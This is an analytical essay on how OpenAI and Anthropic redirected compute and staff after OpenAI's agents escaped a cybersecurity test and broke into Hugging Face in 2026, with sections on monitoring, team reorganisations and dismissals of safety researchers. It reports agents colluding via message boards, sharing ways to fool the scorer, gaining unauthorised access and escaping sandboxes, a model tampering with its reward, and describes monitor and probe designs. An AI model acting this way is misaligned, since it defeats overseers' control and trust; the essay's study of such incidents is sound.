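In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) got out of their test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within a month, OpenAI had paused some of its training and extended its monitoring to much more of its research. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, and Anthropic found that its models had also got into real systems without permission.

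Both companies assigned chips and engineers to keeping their own AI systems under control. Risk-motivated researchers want this work far more than age prediction or flattery tests. But this spending is a reason to take a product job only if staff helped bring it about.

### How OpenAI found out

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off to see the most its models could do. Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving each other messages and sharing ways to cheat. An internal research model never meant for release did most of this.

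Agents got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI staff connected the two events on 20 July, and the company made a public disclosure the next day.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In its technical report, OpenAI says that in late May an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alert led responders to ExploitGym agents doing much the same, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. The responders took the service offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed two days later. The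 leaders in charge of incident response hadn't understood how much the agents were communicating.

OpenAI then invited outside investigators to spend six days at its offices. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI puts more weight on the explanation that the agents were looking for solutions online. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last.

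The investigation can't be used to verify what OpenAI did afterwards. OpenAI limited the review to events up to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes, and could remove non-public information from the published version. The company's planned fixes were also out of scope, so the evidence about which resources moved comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Commenters on an online copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* complained that the team was far too small and its questions too narrow.

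### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the projects one by one to decide which could restart. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

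OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the company's slowdown. One was the attack. The other was OpenAI's conclusion on 7 August that Astra, an unreleased model that took no part in the attack, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability in the company's Preparedness Framework. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that many Astra and cyber projects were still waiting to meet a tougher security standard. Some of the slowdown might have happened without the attack, because OpenAI's own tests had found a dangerous capability.

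A company loses time and money when it stops a training run, but that doesn't by itself redirect resources to safety. The chips might sit idle, or another product team might use them. OpenAI doesn't say what happened to the computing time it freed. It says it moved safety and alignment projects to the new secure systems first, so for a few weeks their researchers could work while others waited. The Superalignment team never had that advantage when it was asking for chips.

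### Twenty percent of what?

The most expensive lasting change may be the monitoring. OpenAI's new system starts with small classifiers that read a model's activations at every token, much like Google's probes. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's written reasoning and actions. For the most serious alerts, the system pages safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

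OpenAI estimates that this takes "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce output, not updating its weights. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference because a model has to attempt a task before the attempt can be scored. The August rule covered any tool use by Astra, as well as training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. It didn't cover pretraining, weight updates or ordinary customer conversations with released models.

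The share of the company's total compute is therefore much smaller:

monitoring's share of company compute = 0.2 × monitored inference's share of company compute

Monitoring takes 1% of OpenAI's compute if monitored inference takes 5%, and 5% if monitored inference takes 25%. OpenAI hasn't published monitored inference's share, so nobody outside the company can work out the true figure for monitoring. It can't be as high as 20%, because monitored inference would then have to use all of the company's compute, leaving none for the monitors.

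Press coverage was inconsistent about what the 20% overhead measures. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described it as "a fifth of the machine". The next day, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) correctly described it as an addition to the cost of whatever the system covers, and reported that OpenAI wouldn't bill customers for it. OpenAI had earlier pledged the same percentage to Superalignment, but as a share of a different total.

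Even a 1% overhead would come to about $180 million a year for a company with Anthropic's compute bill in early 2026, or roughly two-thirds of what the whole AI safety field might cost. Because the overhead is a percentage of current work, it also grows as training grows, unlike the Superalignment pledge. It could still fall for a good reason, as the cost of Anthropic's classifiers did.

### Engineers and alignment training at OpenAI

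OpenAI says in its account of 26 August that it "redirected staff to work on security, safety and alignment", but doesn't say how many. A more specific claim, that a quarter of its production engineers moved to security, comes from an interview with Greg Brockman, the company's president, and isn't in OpenAI's written accounts from August. Readers can't work out how much work moved from that fraction without knowing the total number of production engineers and when those who moved would go back. The fraction is best treated as an executive's rough description of a busy period.

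The company also expanded its alignment training. It now applies its main techniques at more stages of reinforcement learning, and rewards models for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken. It is building training tasks that teach agents to distrust instructions from other agents, because one agent in the July attack had hesitated to run unauthorised code until another told it to go ahead.

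Much of this is closer to engineering than research, and some of it could backfire. The agents had learned to cheat partly because training had rewarded it, and penalising them when graders catch it may only teach them to hide it. Anthropic faced the same problem when it added a new classifier to its training environments, and says it modified the classifier to avoid giving the model a reason to evade it. An engineer on a tight deadline to stop the cheating might easily have skipped that step, but someone who had spent years worrying about deceptive models probably wouldn't have.

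### Anthropic had started in April

On 30 July Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents, after an outside evaluator's test setup mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident five days later. According to Constantin, Anthropic was saying in mid-August that it had no need to slow down. But on 31 August Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (the tasks, tools and scoring a model trains on) for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by then with a new classifier running, but some environments were still awaiting human review.

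In the same post, Anthropic says it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, which is the clearest staffing figure in either company's account. It also took some researchers off pretraining and reinforcement learning and stopped developing most new product features. According to Anthropic, its security team began the effort in early April, and by early summer most teams had met the conditions for going back to their usual work. These dates contradict ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, which presented the 150 engineers as part of the response to the summer's incidents.

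If all 150 stayed for about three months, they did roughly 37 person-years of work, about as much as the 90 or so safety researchers at the four largest companies did in five months of 2025, though the work was very different. Much of what the 150 did was ordinary security, such as removing standing access to customer data and making internal services check each other's identity. Some of it would also make it harder for a thief to take the model weights, or for a misbehaving model to get out of the company's systems.

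Anthropic also overhauled its training environments in the spring. In February it had discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. By April the company was producing environments faster than it could check them, and some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the system, and required each repaired environment to pass a review before reuse. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems ranging from broken tasks to rewards a model could game.

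A product team would want those faults fixed anyway, since a coding model that learns to cheat on tests is a worse coding model. To find out whether the faults also matter for loss of control, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other companies' simulated systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's released models didn't misbehave to the same degree.

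This is the best evidence so far for the strategy's second claim, that some of the work a product needs also reduces catastrophic risk. The evidence is limited because the company ran the experiment itself and used a high concentration of bad environments. But it suggests that the imagined researcher was right to care about a model that lies about running tests, and that the person who maintains the training environments may matter more for catastrophic risk than her job title implies.

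### Where the resources went

Few of the changes fit neatly into one category. The table sorts each by its main purpose and gives its status in the companies' August accounts.

| Change | Main purpose | When it began | Later status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: two-week training pause | Security and monitoring | After the July attack | Over by 18 August |
| OpenAI: largest training run on hold | Monitoring and evidence of alignment | After the July attack | Still on hold on 26 August |
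| OpenAI: wider monitoring | Monitoring | Existed before July, then expanded | Required for the most capable models |
| OpenAI: more alignment training | Alignment, mostly applied | Many methods predate July | Going into the next models |
| OpenAI: a quarter of production engineers | Security | Reportedly after July | Unknown |
| Anthropic: about 150 product engineers | Security, product reliability and privacy | April | Most teams had finished by early summer |
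| Anthropic: overhaul of training environments | Product reliability and alignment | April | Freeze over, new reviews in use |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training paused | Monitoring | After the July incidents | Mostly resumed by 31 August |

Security and monitoring clearly got the most. Whether that counts as catastrophic-risk work depends on the threat. Monitoring that catches agents escaping human control counts, but privacy reviews generally don't. Outsiders can identify much less that went to research into why models become misaligned, or how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic ran its experiment with the 80 environments, and OpenAI studied how its agents had learned to cheat and communicate. OpenAI says it is continuing to invest "aggressively" in alignment research, but gives no amount.

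The emphasis on security isn't surprising. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, told reporters that everything the company was doing was "intended to prevent something like Hugging Face from happening again", according to Outlook Business. It is much easier for an executive to tell whether a leaky test environment has been fixed than whether money has brought anyone closer to supervising a superhuman system. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may look different and says it wants techniques that work against new kinds of misbehaviour, but its most detailed plans are for the kind it has already seen.

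OpenAI's pause in training its latest models for release lasted only two weeks, and most of Anthropic's borrowed engineers had returned to their own teams before the incidents that supposedly prompted their reassignment. The rules seem to have lasted. OpenAI now requires monitoring before certain work can run, and Anthropic requires reviews of training environments. One OpenAI project also seems to have continued. In August the company was building tools to find and halt evaluations across its systems, and by early November its safety news page included a new way to track and stop AI workloads. The assessors who signed agreements with OpenAI that month may be able to check how much the monitors cover.

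### Incident or preparation?

The simplest explanation is that the attack shifted the budget and staff had little influence on it. OpenAI's timeline supports this explanation. Staff saw signs of trouble in late May and again in June, but the tests continued. After the attack became public, teams across the company worked on the response and reported regularly to executives. The agents' behaviour in May was fairly similar in kind to their behaviour in July, but the July incident had an outside victim.

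That doesn't necessarily show that OpenAI ignored its safety staff. The team that noticed the message board may not have understood its importance, or may have told the wrong people. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, blamed the missing monitoring on the company underestimating what the model could do. Brockman makes a similar admission in The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*, soon after OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team that assessed such capabilities. Perhaps somebody argued for wider monitoring in June and lost, but neither company has published records of such arguments. If nobody did, the case is little evidence of whether such arguments work.

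The other explanation is that staff had already built what the company turned to after the incident. Before July, OpenAI was monitoring the written reasoning in many of its frontier training runs and in a significant majority of its internal use of coding agents, but not in the tests where the attack began. OpenAI also says that many of the alignment methods it expanded were "in development well before the incident". Anthropic had been building tools to detect cheating in training since Claude Sonnet 3.7, and in April it described its monitoring of internal coding agents.

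OpenAI had the new monitoring working on major research projects within about a month of discovering the attack. That would have been very hard if its engineers had started from nothing, so the speed also fits Nanda's case for having safety tools ready early.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But that claim needs discounting, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the attack, and the older version might have done worse. OpenAI could also have copied part of the design from published work on probes, without any preparation by its own staff.

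The first explanation fits Anthropic's April effort less well. Three months before the incidents, a security team redirected 150 engineers and some researchers, and its work took priority over research where necessary. However, the team had official authority and was responding to a model capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, so the company might have done much of this for commercial reasons. Anthropic also wrote its account after an embarrassing summer, when it had an interest in showing that it had anticipated the problems.

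The two explanations are compatible. Suppose a researcher has built a monitor, and in a normal year she has a 10% chance of getting the company to use it widely. After a serious incident the chance is 90%, and one year in five brings such an incident. Her overall chance in a given year is then:

(0.8 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.9) = 26%

About 70% of that comes from the years with incidents. These numbers are invented, but they show how the work could be worth doing even though her arguments usually fail, and why an observer would credit the incident. If the company could have bought an equally good monitor elsewhere within a few weeks, her work would only have given it a monitor those few weeks sooner.

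On this evidence, the attack probably explains most of the timing and size of OpenAI's shift in resources, while earlier staff work explains much of how quickly OpenAI could use them well. Staff at Anthropic seem to have influenced the timing more than staff at OpenAI did. Neither case shows a risk-motivated person on a product team redirecting a budget. Anthropic moved product engineers to security, so one who had joined out of concern about catastrophe could have spent that spring on security without having persuaded anyone.

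## Reorganisations, resignations and dismissals at OpenAI

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Twenty House Democrats gave this account, citing The New York Times, in a letter to OpenAI on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Democrats' complaint that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its August reply to an earlier letter.

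If the account is right, staff argued for better monitoring before the attack and lost. The company expanded its monitoring within weeks of the attack. So an employee whose proposal is rejected may still see it adopted months later, provided that she, or someone who remembers it, still works there.

The value of her job therefore depends partly on how long people like her last in such roles. OpenAI offers the most public evidence on this. Most of the people involved worked on dedicated risk teams or in alignment research, not on product teams, so their cases are only indirect evidence. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany product launches, is a closer example of the strategy.

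### The departures of 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024, estimated that departures that year had reduced the number of staff working on AGI safety from about 30 to about 16 by late August (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). AGI safety means keeping very capable future systems under control.

Kokotajlo gave no full list and had left OpenAI four months earlier, so he presumably relied on memory and on friends who still worked there. Deciding who counts as AGI safety staff also takes some judgement. But the names that journalists collected make his estimate believable. In May, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* listed eight recent departures, and Goldman named eight more in August. The total of 16 is slightly more than the 14 that Kokotajlo's figures imply, though he may not have counted all of them. Transformer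 also looked up the people behind a December 2023 announcement of Superalignment research grants. Of the ten who were not administrators or communications staff, three still worked at OpenAI five months later, and one of those three had left by August.

If 15% of staff leave in an ordinary year, a group of 30 would lose about three people in eight months, rather than 14. At the 2024 rate, half the group would leave in about nine months. However, the estimate leaves out new recruits and people who worked on the safety of existing models. Kokotajlo also said that some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams that let them do similar work, so a project could continue after its team was gone.

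### Protest, or giving up

People disagree about what these departures meant. Transformer linked them to the failed attempt to remove Altman, when 95% of staff signed a letter supporting him. Four of the people who later left, including Leike and Kokotajlo, appear not to have signed. On this view, safety-minded staff had lost an internal fight and were leaving in protest. Kokotajlo wrote that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, and he gave up shares so that he could criticise the company.

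But he said nobody had coordinated the wider group's exits. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he told Goldman. He said OpenAI was increasingly marginalising people who thought mainly about AGI safety, and that its communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what research those people could publish. OpenAI told Fortune that it was proud of its safety record and that rigorous debate about risk was crucial.

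Several people fit neither description. OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. John Schulman, a co-founder who moved to Anthropic that August, said publicly that a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving. Leike fits both, since he criticised the company's priorities and said that his team had struggled to get compute. Others left without giving a public reason, but their silence is weak evidence about their reasons, given OpenAI's exit agreements at the time.

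The distinction affects estimates of how long someone's influence lasted. Someone who resigns in protest may still have influence, but someone who resigns because she can no longer do useful work has already lost it, so her leaving date overstates how long it lasted. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had begun to think about leaving before the fight over Altman and should have left then. That suggests he saw little value in at least his last five months. He still thought he had probably made a positive difference at OpenAI, and he didn't regret joining.

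### Closures and mergers

OpenAI also kept changing where its remaining safety staff worked.

| Date | What changed | Where the people or work went |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI closed Superalignment | Other research teams |
| October 2024 | OpenAI closed AGI Readiness | Other teams |
| February 2026 | OpenAI closed Mission Alignment | Other teams |
| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke's exit became public, and safety came under the same executive as research | Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems |
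| End of July 2026 | OpenAI divided Preparedness work by type of risk | Senior staff in existing teams, reporting to Jain |

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024 to work on AI policy independently. Mission Alignment, a small team that promoted OpenAI's mission inside and outside the company, lasted about 17 months. Its head, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist when it closed. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* lists him among the senior people who left in 2026.

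Both teams mostly gave advice, so closing them probably freed few chips. Their members stayed at the company, but their main job was no longer to ask whether OpenAI was ready for what it was building. A risk-motivated researcher can lose most of her influence this way without anyone firing her or rejecting her work.

The July 2026 change was larger. Heidecke had run safety systems for two years, and his work covered alignment, reward rules for training and tests for dangerous capabilities. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, describes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. OpenAI had now put its safety organisation under a research leader twice in less than two years.

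News of the merger came out on 10 July, a day before agents first got into Hugging Face's live systems, so the attack can't have prompted it. The change of leadership came soon after the warnings that OpenAI missed in late May, June and early July, but there is no public evidence that the change contributed to the failure.

### The Preparedness dispute

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, its team for catastrophic risks, at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web that the company had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and had strong leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain as head of safety.

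Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, wrote up the Financial Times report without asking OpenAI for comment, then added OpenAI's denial the next day. She noted that the newspaper hadn't withdrawn its report. The newspaper and OpenAI both accept that senior staff in existing teams now handle particular risks. The work continued, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

The two sides disagree about whether those people still form a team. OpenAI's statement would fit a unit with its own staff, chips and regular meetings, but it might also fit three people in different departments who report to the same executive. Neither side has given the team's headcount or compute before and after July, so it isn't safe to conclude either that OpenAI abolished the team or that the team's resources survived.

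### What a merger can do

The argument for merging safety with research is that research leaders make the important decisions, including what to train, what to reward and when a model is ready. A safety lead who reports to the same executive as the researchers can hear about a training run during planning, when it is still easy to change. A separate team may produce an excellent assessment only after everyone else has committed to a launch date. The same reasoning supports having worried researchers join post-training teams, so anyone who favours that strategy ought to have some sympathy for merging the departments. Anca Dragan's role at Google DeepMind has the same appeal.

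The argument against merging is that it removes a team with its own budget and an overview of the whole problem. Suppose a team of 12 tests for catastrophic risks. An executive who wants to cut it by a quarter has to remove three posts, and somebody will notice. If the 12 are instead split evenly among three larger teams, each manager can lend one person to an urgent product, and the same quarter of the work is lost without anyone deciding to cut it.

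Dividing the work by risk also makes it easier to miss how risks combine. If three leads each accept a 2% chance of a serious failure, and the chances are independent, the company has accepted a nearly 6% chance of at least one. The risks may make each other worse. A model that is good at cyberattacks is more likely to escape a test environment, which matters more if it can also do AI research. Constantin's main worry was that no single team now saw all the risks together. Jain may, but she also runs the rest of safety.

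A single executive may also have to weigh competing aims that two executives would have argued over. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that when OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, Glaese wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outsiders. Korbak, then on OpenAI's safety staff, told colleagues he feared METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry. An independent head of safety might have wanted the same limits, but would have had less reason to prioritise protecting research secrets.

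OpenAI's internal records could show which argument is right. Compute and staff time spent on catastrophic-risk tests before and after July would show whether OpenAI maintained the budget. A list of the delays safety leads requested, and the answers they got, would show whether they gained influence over decisions. It would also help to know whether anyone still writes a single judgement across all the risks before a launch, and whether that person can bypass Glaese and take it to the board.

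One decision since then is some evidence for the merger. On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Jain reportedly said the model had done badly on alignment tests and was more deceptive. After the flattery episode of 2025, the company had said it would be prepared to block a launch over deception. But OpenAI was under heavy outside pressure by September, and a separate safety team might have stopped the model too. OpenAI also released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day, so it still had a new product to sell.

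### Three dismissals

On 1 October, OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety and alignment. Korbak was the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on the investigation and was trying to get AI companies to commit to preserving monitorability. Wang had signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development, and the three credit her with coining the word "pacing" for the idea.

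Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on why companies should keep models' written reasoning readable, and joined OpenAI afterwards, so neither can have worked there for two years. In the summer of 2026, some staff at AI companies were discussing new designs that would let a model think for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel that included the company's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that the company authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

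This was a bigger request of OpenAI than a few chips for deception tests. If a design that hides a model's reasoning also makes the model more capable, a company that rules it out may fall behind competitors that don't. Such details were also commercially sensitive. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak.

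Investigators called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI fired all three in separate meetings at the same hour.

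OpenAI's research leaders said that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the decision to fire them had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In their statement, which The Indian Express (2026) printed in full, they also claimed to have found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. The company told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

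The researchers reject these grounds. Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him no details and nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". METR had hired Greenblatt to help with the investigation, and Korbak says he messaged Greenblatt on OpenAI's own system as well as on Signal. Balesni says managers accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox, had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and reported it when she opened a sensitive message by mistake. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

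On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and several of its safety and advisory bodies. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes them as saying that their contacts with outsiders took place "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". They asked OpenAI to keep working with outside auditors, preserve monitorability and let its researchers talk openly with the rest of the field. They also warned that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI's research leaders agreed in reply that monitorability needed an industry-wide commitment, and said the company was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

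### What remains unverified

Nobody outside the dispute has established what the three shared, if anything, or which policies they broke. All three deny passing on confidential information or being the source for The Information, and Greenblatt denies sharing such information with reporters. The messages that might have settled the matter may no longer exist. Korbak reasonably calls disappearing messages a basic security precaution, but because he used them, he can't now show what he wrote.

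Their record as critics doesn't show that OpenAI fired them for their criticism. Staff who push hardest for outside scrutiny also talk most to outsiders, so an honest search for a leak would probably have led to the same people. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* notes that the firings came weeks after the arrest of a man accused of bugging the company's meeting rooms, so OpenAI's security staff had some reason to be nervous. Anthropic also guards its model designs. When it offered METR staff access similar to an employee's, it excluded model architectures because of the risk of leaks.

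OpenAI's explanation is still hard to accept as it stands. The company has made a serious public accusation without describing the conduct, and its stated reasons don't match what the researchers say it told them in private. Balesni suggested a less sinister possibility, a badly run investigation "mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep" after a difficult summer. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that part of him wished this were true. A badly run investigation fits the known facts about as well as retaliation does.

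If staff who used disappearing messages with recruiters or investors kept their jobs, OpenAI applied its rules selectively. Its account would be more convincing if it has also fired product engineers for similar contacts. The same questions remain open about an earlier case, in April 2024, when the company fired Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

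The House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November. In late November, thezvi still left open whether the dismissals were justified.

The researchers had also predicted that OpenAI might use their firing as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI hasn't simply done so, since METR is one of the four assessors that signed agreements with it in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names the others as Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. But the access is much narrower than the researchers wanted. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, but its first alignment assessment covers one large training run. The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages. Balesni says that auditors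 were already bargaining over small improvements in access during his last week, so the firings can't be the only reason for the narrow terms.

### David Robinson's resignation

Robinson resigned separately in late September, before OpenAI fired the three researchers, and nobody has accused him of mishandling information. He explained his decision in The Atlantic on 3 October, in an essay titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

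Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 frontier model releases, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. Mint calls him the leader of Safety Systems, but Heidecke and then Jain held that post, so Robinson probably led a smaller group within it.

In his essay he criticised OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, finding problems and then strengthening the safeguards. He argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable, and that they grow as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning. Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’* quotes his view that people need to look "deeper than specific rules or new laws". He thought the problem was the companies'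 culture, and that stronger incentives to be careful would have to come from outside.

That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to change a company from a product job. Robinson had a regular place in the release process through a dozen launches, while the imagined researcher would have to fight for one. But a safety report can describe a dangerous model accurately without making it any safer, so his place may have given him less influence than it seems.

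OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was strengthening its security, monitoring and work with outside evaluators. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, days before the essay appeared, supports the first claim. Robinson himself wrote in September that things at OpenAI were changing "significantly by the day", but that he didn't know whether they were changing fast enough. He also acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, which may help explain why the essay got so much attention but doesn't affect whether he is right. He insisted that the decision to speak was his own.

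### What leaving can do

People who leave can tell the public things they couldn't say as employees. Robinson's essay gave readers a specific criticism of how OpenAI releases models, whereas readers of Sharma's farewell letter at Anthropic had to guess at the specifics. Resignations can also draw attention that a technical report doesn't get. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI might wipe out humanity, days after METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack. Within weeks, Amodei and Altman had both endorsed the idea of pacing AI research. Coxon can't take all the credit, because the attack had already alarmed people. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had also called for a slowdown, without resigning, in an open letter in July.

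Public statements by staff can also be cited in lawsuits. In November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes current and former employees who see a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents. Former staff might be able to tell investigators what to ask for, within the limits of their confidentiality agreements. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI says the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

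Employees who leave also lose internal access. Korbak can no longer help METR understand OpenAI's logs, and Balesni can no longer take a proposal to the chief scientist. Because OpenAI changes so fast, what former employees know about it goes out of date within months.

Employees who stay may now matter more, because the new assessors depend on them. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report, explains that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to others. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Wang fears staff will be too scared to tell the assessors what is really going on. Her evidence comes from former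 colleagues and she has a stake in the dispute, but three sudden firings are unlikely to have made staff more willing to talk.

The number of people who remain also affects the choice. Suppose each safety-minded employee has an independent 5% chance each year of stopping a particular bad decision. With 30 of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is 79%. With 16, as in Kokotajlo's estimate for August 2024, it is 56%. Losing the first 14 people therefore lowers the chance by 23 percentage points, and losing the other 16 would lower it by a further 56. Each departure reduces the chance by more than the one before, which fits the argument that the first ten worried employees matter more than the next hundred.

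Kokotajlo warned that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what most people there think and on their incentives. As worried staff leave, the worried staff who remain may seem more extreme to their managers and find it harder to win support. An employee's threat to resign can protect a safety rule while the company still wants to keep her, but she can carry out the threat only once. If she waits until managers have stopped listening to her, the threat may not work because they may want her to leave.

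## Costs of the strategy: honesty, incentives and work given up

Managers are more likely to believe an employee's threat to resign over a safety rule if she has always been open about why she took the job. But openness may make it harder for her to get the compute she came for. Even a researcher who redirects part of a budget has to weigh that against the drawbacks. She may have had to hide her aims, the job may have changed her judgement, her presence may have made the company look safer than it is, and she gave up work she could have done elsewhere.

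### Honesty with the employer

The imagined researcher could get her deception tests run in three ways. She could tell her lead that customers hate a model that lies about running tests, and that she also fears much worse deception from later models. She could say little about her motives and use time and chips she is already allowed to assign. Or, if she expects a refusal, she could ask for compute to study coding accuracy and use it for the deception tests instead.

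A safety-minded employee who argues openly builds trust even when she loses the argument, because her lead knows where she stands and can see over time whether her evidence holds up. But some colleagues will dismiss whatever she finds as campaigning. Carlsmith was unusually open. Before he started at Anthropic, he showed its communications staff a draft describing his doubts about the company and then published it, so nobody there can say he hid his views.

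An employee can honestly use discretion if the company really granted it. She should be willing to describe her project accurately to anyone who asks, and she shouldn't rely on nobody asking. The responsible-AI employee who avoided the word "ethics" and offered product teams a better product was within these limits if the product did get better, because the reason she gave was then true, even though she left out another.

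The company owns the chips, and a researcher's good intentions don't entitle her to them. Her lead can approve spending on the company's purposes, which at some companies arguably include preventing a catastrophe. A researcher at Anthropic could fairly cite the company's stated public purpose when requesting compute, but she can't decide alone how much compute that purpose requires. If she hides what a project is for, she takes that decision away from the people responsible for it.

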